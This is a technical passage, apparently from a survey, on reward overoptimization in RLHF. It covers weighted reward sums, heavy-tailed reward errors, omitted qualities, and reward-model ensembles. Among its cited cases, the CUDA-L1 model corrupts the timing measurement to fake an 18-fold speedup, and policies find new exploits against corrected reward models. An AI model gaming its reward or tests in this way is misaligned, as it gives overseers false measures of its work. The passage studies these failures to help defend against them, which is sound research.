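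Positive correlations cause a different problem when they come from a flaw that the rewards share. Gans models an imperfect reward as a mixture of true quality and a spurious feature, and shows that the spurious part contributes its own exponential factor to the policy, whose influence can grow as λ shrinks. When the rewards in a weighted sum share a spurious feature, the factors it contributes through each reward multiply.

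Suppose that four equally weighted rewards each equal a separate quality plus 0.5 times the length of the response, and that the four qualities and length are independent and normally distributed with a variance of one. The correlation between any two rewards is then only 0.2. At the same KL divergence, optimizing the sum raises each reward's proxy score 63% as much as optimizing that reward alone would. It raises the quality behind each reward only 40% as much, but raises length 1.58 times as much, because length contributes to all four rewards and each quality contributes to only one.

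This breaks the assumption about a component's own score in a second way, since the same rise in the proxy score now comes more from length and less from quality. If the common factor were something desirable, such as clear writing that makes answers both more helpful and safer, the same arithmetic would favour summing. A developer cannot tell these cases apart from the correlation coefficient alone, but can do so by applying the covariance formula to length, or to any other suspected flaw, using responses from the starting policy.

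### Components with different amounts of data

The calculations so far treat the components as equally reliable, but in the earlier example the helpfulness model was trained on 300,000 comparisons and the safety model on 3,000. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more data led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. If the two models receive equal pressure, the gold reward for safety should therefore peak first.

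Aouad and colleagues propose that the useful KL budget is some multiple of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which allows a rough estimate of the difference. Applying this law to a sum is an extrapolation. It assumes that each component's budget limits only its own share of the KL divergence, which is c² for uncorrelated rewards, and that the unknown multiple is the same for both. The logarithms of 300,000 helpfulness comparisons and 3,000 safety comparisons are 12.6 and 8.0. With equal shares, safety would therefore reach its budget at a total divergence about 63% as large as the one at which helpfulness would. Between these two points, further training would still improve helpfulness, while safety would stay flat or decline.

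If the estimate is right, the developer could make both rewards reach the point of overoptimization at the same time by giving each a share of the divergence proportional to the logarithm of the amount of its data. For uncorrelated rewards with equal variances, the weight on helpfulness would be only about 1.26 times the weight on safety, even though helpfulness has a hundred times as much data.

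## When one reward has extreme errors or a quality is left out

The calculations so far assume that rewards follow normal distributions, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Under this assumption, a reward's share of the optimization depends on its weight and variance, so a small weight keeps a poor reward fairly harmless. This is no longer true if the reward occasionally gives an enormous score to a worthless response. The weighted sum also doesn't protect a quality that has no reward, because that quality's weight is zero.

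### Light and heavy tails

Let T(t) be the probability that a reward's error exceeds t. The error is heavy-tailed if T(t) shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, so that e^(st) T(t) grows without limit for every s > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. A normal error is light-tailed and exceeds ten standard deviations about once in 10^23 draws. An error with T(t) = t^−3 is heavy-tailed. It exceeds 10 once in a thousand draws and 100 once in a million.

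Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty protects against a flawed reward can depend on this difference. They write the proxy reward as the sum of true quality (utility) and an error. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from it.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, raise the probability of responses that score above t to c/t, and scale down all the others slightly. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, because a fraction c/t of responses now score at least t. The KL divergence is about

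(c/t) × log(c/(t T(t))).

If T(t) = t^−3, then with c = 1 and t = 1,000, one response in a thousand scores above the threshold instead of one in a billion, and the divergence is about 0.014 nats. With c = 100 and t = 1,000,000, the average reward rises a hundred times as much, but the divergence falls to 0.003 nats. If the reward were normally distributed, log(1/T(t)) would grow like t²/2, so the divergence would be about ct/2 and would increase with the threshold.

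Nearly all responses from the new policy are the same as before, so utility hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues proved that if utility is light-tailed, it returns to its starting level as the divergence approaches zero. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which reward is unlimited but utility is no better than the starting model's. They proved that such policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on the algorithm.

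The result is much better with light-tailed errors. If utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as λ falls to zero. The exponential formula makes this plausible because it has separate factors for utility and error, so when the two are independent, utility changes exactly as it would if training had optimized utility alone.

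### What independence rules out

The guarantee for light tails requires the error to be independent of utility, though the existence result for heavy tails does not. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which utility follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with a utility between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet a very high score almost always comes from a large error, and therefore from a response with a utility of at most 1. As the score grows, average utility approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because responses with a utility near 1 need a smaller error to reach a given score. With either limit, average utility stops rising while the score keeps growing.

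This kind of dependence may explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward decline. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation, but they acknowledge that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' study may have had heavy-tailed errors.

Later measurements make dependence look common. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had a larger variance. If both sets of scores are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c < σ_w, best-of-n first selects correct answers more often as n grows. Incorrect answers catch up at about

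n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Overoptimization does not require a heavy tail. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones and have a standard deviation of 1. Incorrect answers catch up at about 3,000 samples if their standard deviation is 1.25, and at about 7 samples if it is 1.5.

Dependence between error and quality can also make a heavy tail more damaging. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which extreme optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, constructed an example of the strong form in which large errors tend to accompany low quality. As the proxy score rises, average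 quality falls to its minimum instead of returning to its starting level.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were also normal. Sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and this would raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

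Tail measurements can mislead, however. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of toxicity scores, a number that is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavier one. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Scores confined between 0 and 1 also falsely appeared to have a heavy tail until Zhou converted them to an unbounded scale. Zhou did not retest the reward models that Kwa and colleagues used, but points out that Kwa's team never checked how stable its estimates were.

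Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to attack a Skywork reward model with token sequences that did not have to make sense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than that of a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A light tail in sampled responses is therefore weak evidence about the scores that strong optimization can reach. This does not contradict the earlier measurements, because the theorems concern the tail under the starting policy, where such sequences are very rare.

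### One heavy-tailed reward in a sum

A weight changes the scale of an error's tail but not whether the tail is heavy. If an error X has tail probability T(t), the weighted error wX exceeds t with probability T(t/w). For T(t) = t^−3 this is w³t^−3, which differs from T(t) only by a constant factor and so shrinks at the same rate. Every heavy-tailed error stays heavy-tailed under the definition, because e^(st) T(t/w) equals e^(sw × t/w) T(t/w), which grows without limit for every s > 0.

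One heavy-tailed component with any positive weight makes the whole sum heavy-tailed, unless errors in other components happen to cancel it. Independent light-tailed errors cannot do this. The total exceeds t whenever the heavy-tailed term exceeds t + a and the other terms together exceed −a. For a large enough constant a, the other terms do so at least half the time, so the probability that the total exceeds t is at least half the probability that the heavy-tailed term exceeds t + a.

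Suppose the helpfulness model has a weight of 1 and a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. A brevity score has a weight of 0.1 and an independent error that exceeds t with probability t^−3, for t above 1. The table compares the two errors' contributions to the weighted sum.

| Size of error in the sum | From helpfulness (normal) | From brevity (heavy-tailed) |
|---|---|---|
| above 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 8,000 |
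| above 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 27,000 |
| above 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 74,000 |
| above 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 125,000 |
| above 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 216,000 |

Combined errors larger than about 4.2 standard deviations of the helpfulness error come mostly from brevity. Yet the brevity error accounts for only 0.7% of the variance of the combined error, so a developer who divided the optimization pressure in proportion to variance, as the normal model does, would think the brevity error negligible.

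Lowering the weight helps when the search is limited. Best-of-n reaches the crossover in the table at roughly 74,000 samples. If the developer cuts the weight on brevity from 0.1 to 0.01, the crossover moves to 5.7 standard deviations, which takes about 190 million samples to reach. In theory, lowering the weight does not help under a KL penalty, because the policy constructed above earns unlimited reward at vanishing divergence for any positive weight. In the exponential formula, the average of exp(R/λ) is infinite for every λ, so the objective has no maximum. Real models have a finite set of possible responses, so the reward has a maximum, but it may be very high.

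The damage also spreads to components whose own reward models are accurate. Kwa and colleagues considered an optimizer that accepts any response with a score above t. If the error is independent of everything else in the score and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average of everything else returns to its starting value as t grows. When one of several independent quantities is heavy-tailed, an extremely large sum usually comes from a single extreme value. In the example, selecting the very highest sums would therefore leave true helpfulness no better than at the start.

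Zhang and colleagues tested heavier tails by raising a single proxy reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, but in training with a KL penalty, the gold reward still rose and then collapsed. Best-of-n on that reward alone would select the same responses before and after the transformation, since it uses only the ranking. Best-of-n on a weighted sum could select different ones, because the size of each score determines how much it counts against the others.

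### The constant exchange rate

In a weighted sum, a gain of one unit in r_i makes up for a loss of w_i/w_j units in r_j, whether r_j is high or already disastrously low. With weights of 0.6 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0.1 for brevity, one point of brevity is worth a third of a point of safety. If a bug in the brevity formula adds three extra points, a response can lose a full point of safety and keep the same total. If the bug adds ten, it outweighs the loss of a full point in both helpfulness and safety. If the error in one component has no upper limit, it can offset any finite loss in the others.

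Bounding every component limits how much a flaw in one of them can add to the total. If each score lies between 0 and 1, brevity can add at most 0.1, enough to offset a loss of a third of a point in safety. Bounds also rule out catastrophic Goodhart at low divergence. If the sum can vary only within a range B, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the gain in reward to B√(KL/2). At 0.003 nats, the gain is at most 4% of the range, whereas the heavy-tailed reward above gained more than 100 points. But helpfulness can still outweigh safety in a bounded sum, because it can contribute up to 0.6, twice as much as a perfect safety score.

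Rewards for fast code show the benefit and limits of a cap. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model trained to speed up programs for graphics processors learned to create extra streams of work that corrupted the timing. The measured speedup was 18-fold, but the computation was no faster. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) describes a reward for similar programs that sums three terms: 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for correct output, and the smaller of 0.375(log₂ s)² and 1.5 for a speedup of s. Without the cap of 1.5, a false 18-fold speedup would earn 6.5, more than four times the reward for compiling and correctness together. With the cap, it earns 1.5, the same as a genuine fourfold speedup. The cap removes the incentive to find more extreme timing errors, but the 18-fold error still earns the maximum speedup reward.

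A bounded reward can also work better without reward hacking. *CUDA Agent* (2026) compared training on the raw speedup ratio with training on fixed rewards for reaching performance milestones. Both produced correct programs at similar rates, but the raw ratio led to substantially slower programs, which the paper attributes to noisy run times.

Bounding a reward discards useful information when the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward can remove the incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. The bound must also apply to each response's score. If a developer instead applies a bounded function to the policy's average reward, rare extreme scores can still raise that average until the function is near its maximum. The KL penalty then favours policies that reach this point with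 little divergence and no improvement in utility. Later methods replace hard caps with transforms that give diminishing returns.

### A quality with no reward

Bounding the rewards does not protect a quality that is missing from the sum. Its weight is zero, so any gain in the rewarded qualities raises the sum, no matter how much the missing quality declines.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled this case without measurement error in the rewards. The state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility increases with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. An AI system optimizes a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

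If the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and improve its score.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which this is guaranteed to make the person arbitrarily worse off:

- For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
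- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The reason is that lowering an omitted attribute and raising a rewarded one increases the proxy score even of the highest-scoring feasible state at or above any given level of utility. The feasible state with the best proxy score overall must therefore have utility below that level. The boundedness condition holds, for example, if returns diminish (the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute grows), utility and resource costs are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some positive amount. These assumptions are sufficient for the theorem but not necessary.

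Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3, diversity and well-being start at 6.4, and none can fall below zero. Utility is then 18.8 at the start. If the system raises revenue and engagement equally at the expense of the other two, utility rises to 20 when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1 when revenue and engagement are each 7.07 and the others are zero. This rise and fall resembles the one Gao and colleagues measured, even though the rewards for revenue and engagement are perfectly accurate.

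The theorem assumes optimization without limit and attributes that compete for resources. Early in training, a chatbot may be able to improve in several ways at once, and an omitted quality that correlates positively with the rewards will then improve too. A KL penalty or early stopping can also halt training before the decline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system holds all omitted attributes constant, a suitable proxy cannot be overoptimized. A KL penalty is a rough substitute because it discourages change in general, not just change in the omitted attributes.

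### How much to reward what can be measured

Economists had studied the same problem in how people are paid. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss whether schools should pay teachers according to test scores. Tests measure basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking, so a bonus for test scores leads teachers to put less effort into encouraging those qualities. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their theory to AI systems.

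Let B_1 be the value of a little more effort on basic skills and B_2 the value of a little more on higher-order thinking. Let D be the effort on thinking skills that each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces. If tests measure basic skills without error, the optimal bonus rate is

B_1 − D B_2.

If the two kinds of effort are equally valuable and fully displace each other, the best bonus is zero, even with perfect tests. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking skills, D is negative and the bonus should exceed B_1.

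Holmstrom and Milgrom use a similar argument to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If these qualities are essential and compete with speed for the contractor's effort, a contractor offered a bonus for speed will put no effort into them, so a fixed payment is best. The argument assumes that the contractor will do some careful work without a bonus.

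In RLHF, the starting policy supplies some of the unmeasured quality without a reward, and the KL penalty plays the part of the cost of effort. Suppose that a measured and an unmeasured quality follow a joint normal distribution with variances of one and correlation ρ, and that λ reflects the real cost of divergence. Training that raises the measured quality by one unit changes the unmeasured one by ρ, so D = −ρ and the optimal weight on the measured reward is

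B_1 + ρB_2.

If the measured and unmeasured qualities are equally valuable and have a correlation of −0.6, the best weight on the reward is 0.4 instead of 1. If the unmeasured quality is twice as valuable, the best weight is −0.2, which penalizes the measured quality.

### When another component helps

If a developer can measure the missing quality, adding it to the sum means that any loss in it lowers the total reward. Whether this helps overall depends on the qualities that are still missing. Suppose that helpfulness, brevity and accuracy have equal variance, and that brevity has a correlation of −0.5 with each of the other two, which are uncorrelated with each other. The table uses the normal model to compare training on helpfulness alone with training on helpfulness plus brevity, at the same KL divergence. Each value is a multiple of the gain from optimizing that quality alone.

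| Quality | Reward for helpfulness | Reward for helpfulness and brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brevity | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy (never rewarded) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding a reward for brevity reverses the loss in brevity but causes an equal loss in accuracy, so the total does not change. If brevity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.2 instead, the total would rise to 0.8. A new reward is therefore most useful when the current rewards are reducing the quality it measures and when it conflicts little with the qualities still unmeasured. Its error also needs to be light-tailed or bounded, because a heavy-tailed error could make a light-tailed sum heavy-tailed.

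Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar pattern in practice, where reducing one flaw made others worse. Adding a length penalty to GRPO training shortened the responses as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

Correcting a reward model can have the same effect as adding a penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model on examples of the exploits a policy had found. A new policy trained against the corrected model still improved at first on MindEval, a separate evaluation, and then declined while its reward kept rising. Most of the new policy's exploits were new. The paper proposes adding penalties during training as new exploits appear.

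Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reached a similar conclusion in a theoretical analysis. If the system wastes no resources, a developer can guarantee that small changes are improvements by rewarding the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. The developer must then choose which attributes to reward again, because the most valuable ones change as the system improves some and neglects others.

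Choosing again requires measuring the current policy's responses. Lamparth proved that successful correction, a shift to another bias and overcorrection can all look identical on a fixed set of test responses, even to an evaluator who knows every response's true reward. The covariance formula can use the starting policy's responses to predict early damage, but a developer who relies on those responses throughout training can miss a loss that appears only after the policy has changed.

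## Averaging several models of the same quality

The average of an ensemble of five helpfulness models has the same form as a weighted sum of helpfulness, safety and brevity rewards, with all weights equal. The two sums behave differently under optimization because only the ensemble's models all measure the same quality.

### What an average cancels

Suppose that true helpfulness has a variance of one among responses to a prompt. Each model's score equals true helpfulness plus an independent normal error, also with a variance of one. The average of m scores then equals true helpfulness plus an error with a variance of 1/m. At distance d, true helpfulness rises by √2 d times its correlation with the average, which is

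√(m/(m + 1)).

This factor is 0.71 with one model and 0.91 with five. If the developer holds λ fixed instead of d, five models raise helpfulness as much as one does, but with 40% less KL divergence, because less of the policy's movement goes into exploiting errors.

If the five models instead measure five unrelated qualities, each with an error as large as before, then each model adds one unit of variance from its quality and one from its error. Error therefore makes up half the variance of the sum, regardless of the number of models. The sum has a correlation of 0.71 with the total of the true qualities, the same as a single model has with the quality it measures. Each quality rises by only 0.32 × √2 d, because the optimization is spread across all five.

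Models of one quality seldom make fully independent errors. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average error has a variance of

1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m,

which never falls below ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this standard formula to work out how many independent models an ensemble is worth. The answer is m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models is worth only two independent ones. The table gives the gain in true quality as a multiple of √2 d, with the total of the different qualities rescaled to a variance of one.

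| Number of models | One quality, independent errors | One quality, error correlation 0.5 | Different qualities, total | Different qualities, each one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| unlimited | 1 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0 |

Averaging should also change where overoptimization begins. Under Gao and colleagues' interpretation of their constants, cancelling noise raises α. If five models with independent errors raise α by 29% (from 0.71 to 0.91) and leave β unchanged, the best-of-n peak is 29% further away and 67% higher. A sum of unrelated qualities could at best postpone a component's peak without raising it. If the models also fail in different ways outside their training data, averaging should reduce β too.

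### Shared errors

Measured correlations between AI judges are high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. By the formula above, adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set if their errors were independent.

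Measuring disagreement within an ensemble does not help a developer detect errors that all the models share. Suppose that every helpfulness model gives three extra points to any response containing a list. Their scores would be the same if lists really made responses three points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, no statistic computed from the models' scores alone can identify a shared error. The developer needs an outside measure of quality, and noise in that measure also looks like a shared error.

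Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat each reward model as an independent draw from the distribution of models that a training procedure could produce. Let r̄ be the average over that distribution. They proved that, if all rewards are bounded, the gold reward of a policy optimized for the average of n models converges, as n grows, to that of a policy optimized for r̄. If r̄ equals the gold reward, the ensemble does as well in the limit as training on the gold reward itself. If every model has the same bias, r̄ has it too, and the policy converges to one optimized for the biased reward.

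The proof first bounds the difference in gold reward between two optimal policies by a constant times the root-mean-square difference between their reward functions, measured on the starting policy's responses. The average of n independent draws differs from r̄ by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the gap in gold reward shrinks at least that fast. But if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and λ is 0.1, the constant's worst-case value is about 5 billion. The theorem shows what large ensembles converge to, but it doesn't guarantee that five models are enough, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments.

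In the theorem's sense, five models fine-tuned from one pretrained model are independent draws from the models that this pretrained model can yield. Any bias they all inherit from it is part of r̄.

### The first experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. The researchers rebuilt Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the gold reward and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. The five proxies in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the initial values of the layer that outputs the score and in the order of the data.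 In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

They compared three ways of combining the scores r_1 to r_m:

- The mean, (1/m) Σ r_i.
- Worst-case optimization, which uses the lowest score, min r_i.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization, which uses the mean minus γ times the variance of the m scores. (Coste and colleagues write λ for this coefficient, which here denotes the KL coefficient.)

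Suppose that five models give one response 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and −0.4, and all five give a second response 0.5. The first response has the higher mean, 0.6, but its lowest score is −0.4 and its uncertainty-weighted score with γ = 0.5 is 0.47. Both are below 0.5, so both conservative rules favour the second response.

With best-of-n up to 12,500 samples and proxies of 44 million parameters, all three rules improved the final gold score over the average single model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two conservative rules showed no overoptimization, while the mean showed it only with noisy labels.

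PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, they prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. Gold reward was still stable when the researchers extended a run with noisy labels from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered the gold reward. Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, training on the mean increased the variance among the five scores about 2.5 times, while an uncertainty penalty with γ = 0.1 limited the increase to about 20%.

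Coste and colleagues also compared the responses of the final policies optimized against ensembles with those of policies optimized against single proxies. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the ensemble policy's response had the higher gold reward when the proxies were trained on noisy labels.

| Proxy size and method | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-n | 57.7 | 61.3 |
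| 44 million, best-of-n | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-n | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| 7 million, PPO | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion, PPO | 56.2 | 63.1 |

With the 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n, the worst-case rule won 58.3% of comparisons, so the three rules were almost indistinguishable. Caution helped mainly with PPO, by seven to eight percentage points.

A developer could not have avoided the need for an ensemble by picking the proxy with the lowest validation loss. Among the 44-million-parameter models, the one with the highest loss on clean labels was not overoptimized under best-of-n, while some with lower losses were.

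The setting favoured ensembles in one respect. The labels came from another reward model, with some flipped at random, so they lacked the systematic quirks of human judgement that every proxy might learn and extrapolate.

### Ensembles trained on human preferences

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human data and a source of diversity that takes more compute. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds. They fine-tuned each one five times per task, also with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. Each ensemble had five members, which either shared a pretraining seed or all had different ones.

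The 25 models were nearly interchangeable on held-out data like their training data. On the Reddit task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Optimization revealed their differences. Two models gave the same summary the highest score out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they did not. Selecting the top summary raised the score from the model used for selection by 2.21 points on average. Scores from models with the same pretraining seed rose 89% as much, and scores from models with other pretraining seeds rose 76% as much. Models with the same pretraining seed therefore missed over half of the error that differently pretrained models detected.

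Training on comparisons determines only the difference between two responses' scores, so each reward model's scores can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. This causes a problem when taking the median or minimum across models. For example, the lowest of five scores might always come from the model with the lowest constant. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulled the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

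They tested the mean, the median, the mean minus one standard deviation, and the minimum. The table shows how often, in percent, the best-of-n response beat one from the starting policy for the 3-billion-parameter reward models. They used n = 64 for Reddit and n = 32 for dialogue, and judged the results with a larger reward model that had a held-out accuracy of 79.5% on the Reddit task.

| Rule | Reddit, same pretraining | Reddit, different pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining |
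|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3 | – | 77.9 | – |
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Mean minus deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

Varying the pretraining seed raised the benefit of averaging from 2.0 to 4.7 points on Reddit and from 2.6 to 3.7 points on dialogue.

The peak moves in the reinforcement learning runs. The next table gives the larger reward model's score after dialogue training with the smallest proxies, at three KL coefficients. Lower coefficients mean more optimization, and both ensembles use the mean of their members' rewards.

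| KL coefficient | Single model | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single model, the score had already begun to decline at a coefficient of 0.05. The ensemble with different pretraining was still improving at that point, reached a higher score, and declined much less at 0.025. This matches the calculation with α, which predicts that averaging makes the peak later and higher but does not remove it.

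The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the proxies, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data, to evaluate policies trained with the 3-billion-parameter proxies. Its ratings confirmed that ensembles did better than single models, but showed more overoptimization under reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's scores had.

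Some exploits remained even when the models in an ensemble were pretrained with different seeds. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% after training on the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly amplified both. News summaries became short and omitted numbers, since a summary with few details contains few factual errors. Ensembles helped little on this task, and different pretraining seeds made hardly any difference.

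In all these cases the ensemble members rewarded the same behaviour. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well where preferred and rejected responses are hard to tell apart, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, making even the lowest of five scores too high.

### What caution costs

A conservative rule protects against a stray high score, but it also penalizes a good response that one model underrates. Suppose four of five models score a response correctly and the fifth is wrong by 2.5 points. The table shows how far each rule's combined score is from the correct one.

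| Rule | Fifth model too high | Fifth model too low |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0 | −1.0 |
| Minimum | 0 | −2.5 |

When errors are independent and normal, the mean is the best of these rules. The mean of five errors with a variance of one has a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.29 for the median and 0.45 for the minimum. Under mild optimization, the gain in true quality is therefore multiplied by 0.91 with the mean, 0.88 with the median and 0.83 with the minimum. Taking the lowest of five scores works about as well as averaging two. The three rules rank in the same order in the Reddit results with different pretraining.

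Heavy-tailed errors reverse the ranking. Suppose that five models have independent errors that average zero and have the t^−3 tail of the earlier example, so that each error exceeds 10 once in a thousand responses. The mean of the five errors exceeds 10 about once in 25,000 responses, because a single error of 50 is enough. The median exceeds 10 about once in 100 million responses, because three errors must exceed 10 at once, and the minimum does so once in 10^15, because all five must. If even one model's scores are light-tailed, so is the minimum, because it can never be higher than that model's score. Using the minimum then rules out the policies that Kwa and colleagues constructed. The mean still has a heavy tail if only one model does.

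Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the rules of Coste and colleagues from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift belief towards the models with low scores but pays τ for each unit of KL divergence. The resulting reward is

−τ log[(1/m) Σ exp(−r_i/τ)].

This approaches the mean as τ grows large and the minimum as τ approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with γ = 1/(2τ). Hahami and colleagues propose setting τ equal to the KL coefficient so that developers don't have to tune γ.

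That proposal fits the experiments poorly. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would make γ 50, a hundred times the value in their comparisons. The response with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and −0.4 would then receive −12, although no model scored it below −0.4. The exact formula gives −0.38, close to the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues warn that the variance penalty can push the result below every model's score when τ is small. They also calculate that a variance estimate from five models has a typical error of about 71%, so a large γ mostly amplifies noise.

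Eisenstein and colleagues compared the rules by the larger reward model's average score, using the 3-billion-parameter models with different pretraining. Both alternatives to the mean lost a substantial part of its improvement over a single model. The minimum kept 61% of that improvement on Reddit and only 39% on dialogue, while the mean minus one standard deviation kept 80% and 54%. With the smallest models on Reddit, however, the mean minus one standard deviation did slightly better than the mean, winning 73.1% of comparisons compared with the mean's 72.1%.

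Reinforcement learning gave mixed results. In the dialogue runs with the smallest proxies and a KL coefficient of 0.025, subtracting the standard deviation raised the score from 0.04 to 0.24 when the members shared their pretraining, but lowered it from 1.22 to 0.64 when they did not.

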